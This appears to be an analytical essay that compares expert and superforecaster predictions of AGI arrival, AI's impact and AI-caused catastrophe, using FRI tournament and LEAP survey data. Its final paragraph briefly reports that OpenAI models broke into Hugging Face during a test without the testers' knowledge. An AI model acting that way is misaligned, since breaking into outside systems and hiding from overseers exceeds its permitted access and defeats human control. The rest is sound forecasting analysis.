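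The question counted AGI as having arrived once more than half of the panel agreed that it existed. The system had to be on sale and to do at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation better than a 90th-percentile professional, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. Assuming it happens before then, the experts' median year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. Superforecasters also expected AI to be able to do eight-hour programming tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, while experts expected this by 2030. In the 2022 tournament, by contrast, superforecasters had expected "advanced AI" 14 years later than domain experts.

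An 80% chance of AGI, with an even chance that it arrives by 2047 if it arrives at all, implies a probability of about 40% by that year. In 2022, the superforecasters put the probability that Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists at 20.5%. The two forecasts used different definitions and came from different people, but superforecasters now seem to think AGI by mid-century is about twice as likely as they did then.

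FRI also asked how much AI would affect society by 2040. For this it used the Technological Richter Scale, devised by the statistician and writer Nate Silver, which ranks technologies by their impact. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards. Electricity is at level 8 (the technology of a century), agriculture at level 9 (a millennium) and the rise of humans at level 10 (an epoch). These are the average probabilities from 2026:

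| Impact of AI by 2040 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Level 8 | 35% | 34% |
| Level 9 | 24% | 23% |
| Level 10 | 11% | 8.5% |

This question concerns AI's power more directly than a test score does, and FRI had asked the panel the same question nine months earlier. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between the groups shrank by about half. The superforecasters' most common choice for the likeliest outcome changed from a technology of the decade in 2025 to a technology of the century in 2026.

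Superforecasters changed their minds about AI's effects roughly twice as much as the experts did. Many of the tournament's superforecasters had doubted that AI would have this kind of effect on the world. These are the best data on whether superforecasters changed their minds, because the same people answered twice.

### Their forecasts of catastrophe

In 2025 and 2026, superforecasters do not appear to have published any forecasts of AI-caused extinction. The closest substitute is a question about catastrophe, as the tournament defined it, that FRI put to LEAP in May and June 2026. The 2026 medians come from insider.gr's Greek summary of a Bloomberg article. The table compares them with the tournament's medians.

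| AI-caused catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| LEAP superforecasters, 2026 | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |
| Tournament domain experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |

Superforecasters gave almost the same probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 as they had in 2022, even though AI had advanced faster than they expected over the four years. Their forecast would have had to be 5%, about twice what they gave, to match the rise on Metaculus. The 2022 medians imply that they thought about 18% of such catastrophes would end in extinction. If they still thought so, their forecast for extinction would be about 0.43%, compared with 0.38% in 2022.

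The forecast for 2100 is a weak test, however, because superforecasters' probability of AGI by then rose only from 75% in the tournament to 80% in LEAP. If they thought AGI was as dangerous as before, their forecast of catastrophe should have risen from 2.13% to about 2.3%, which is close to the actual 2.4%. The forecast for 2050 is a better test, because they now thought AGI was about twice as likely by then. At the same level of danger, their forecast of catastrophe should have risen from 0.73% to about 1.5%, but it rose only to 0.88%. Timing might explain some of that shortfall, since AGI that arrives in 2047 has little time to cause a catastrophe by 2050. The forecast for 2030 rose tenfold, in the direction the capability view predicts, but the probabilities are too small for forecasters to estimate reliably.

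The ratio between the two groups' forecasts for 2100 fell from 5.6 in the tournament to about two in LEAP, almost entirely because the experts' forecasts changed. That change probably reflects whom FRI asked, since the tournament's domain experts had worked on AI risk and most of LEAP's experts specialize in other aspects of AI. The smaller ratio therefore doesn't show that the two camps' views have converged.

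Different dates for AGI can't explain the twofold difference that remains in LEAP between experts' and superforecasters' probabilities of catastrophe, because the superforecasters' median date is earlier. Different expectations of much more powerful AI might explain part of it. The experts' probability for level 10 on Silver's scale was 1.3 times the superforecasters', well below the twofold ratio for catastrophe.

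The Forecasting Research Institute also asked the panel to assume either slow or rapid AI progress by 2030, using scenarios like those in its survey of economists. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress was slow and 10% if it was rapid. Forecasters thought that faster progress would leave governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective measures before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

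The median expert treats AI progress as very important to the risk. Superforecasters seem to as well, since insider.gr reports that both groups' estimates of the chance of catastrophe roughly doubled when they assumed rapid progress. If so, the experts' estimate was still about twice the superforecasters', as it had been without that assumption.

Superforecasters were not generally reluctant to predict harm from AI. They gave a 70% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, while the experts gave 62%. The experts gave higher probabilities than the superforecasters only for much larger disasters.

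### Why stable forecasts are hard to interpret

A forecaster can be surprised by a test score without concluding that AI will be more powerful. In late 2025, the median LEAP expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the problems in a difficult programming test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that earlier systems had each solved one of the 15 problems, but together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five, so the best single system's score rose fivefold, while the number of problems that at least one AI could solve rose by two. A forecaster who focused on the second figure would see less reason to change a forecast for 2100.

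Recent AI progress has not surprised everybody. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares survey forecasts with the results of several tests. The median forecast for the top score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best system scored 40.7%. Forecasts for AI research tasks were also about right, though the median for Cybench, a test of hacking skill, was 20 percentage points too low. People who already expected fast progress would have had little reason to become more worried in 2025.

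People may also revise their forecasts slowly. Many tournament participants had defended a number in writing for months and may have felt committed to it. A new panel avoids that problem, but its members have no earlier forecasts to revise. FRI has reported no earlier answers from LEAP's superforecasters to the question on catastrophe, so nobody can check whether those who raised their expectations of AI's impact most also became more worried.

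Forecasts can also stay flat because two changes offset each other. A superforecaster might have come to expect powerful AI sooner but also become more confident that people would control it, much as the policy response in 2023 reassured some concerned participants. Her overall risk forecast would barely move, even though her expectations about capability had a large effect on it.

The same ambiguity will affect the next round of forecasts. LEAP's survey on catastrophe closed on 10 June 2026, before OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, without the knowledge of the researchers running the test. Superforecasters who have become more worried since the disclosure may be reacting to what the models could do, or to their developers' failure to control them.
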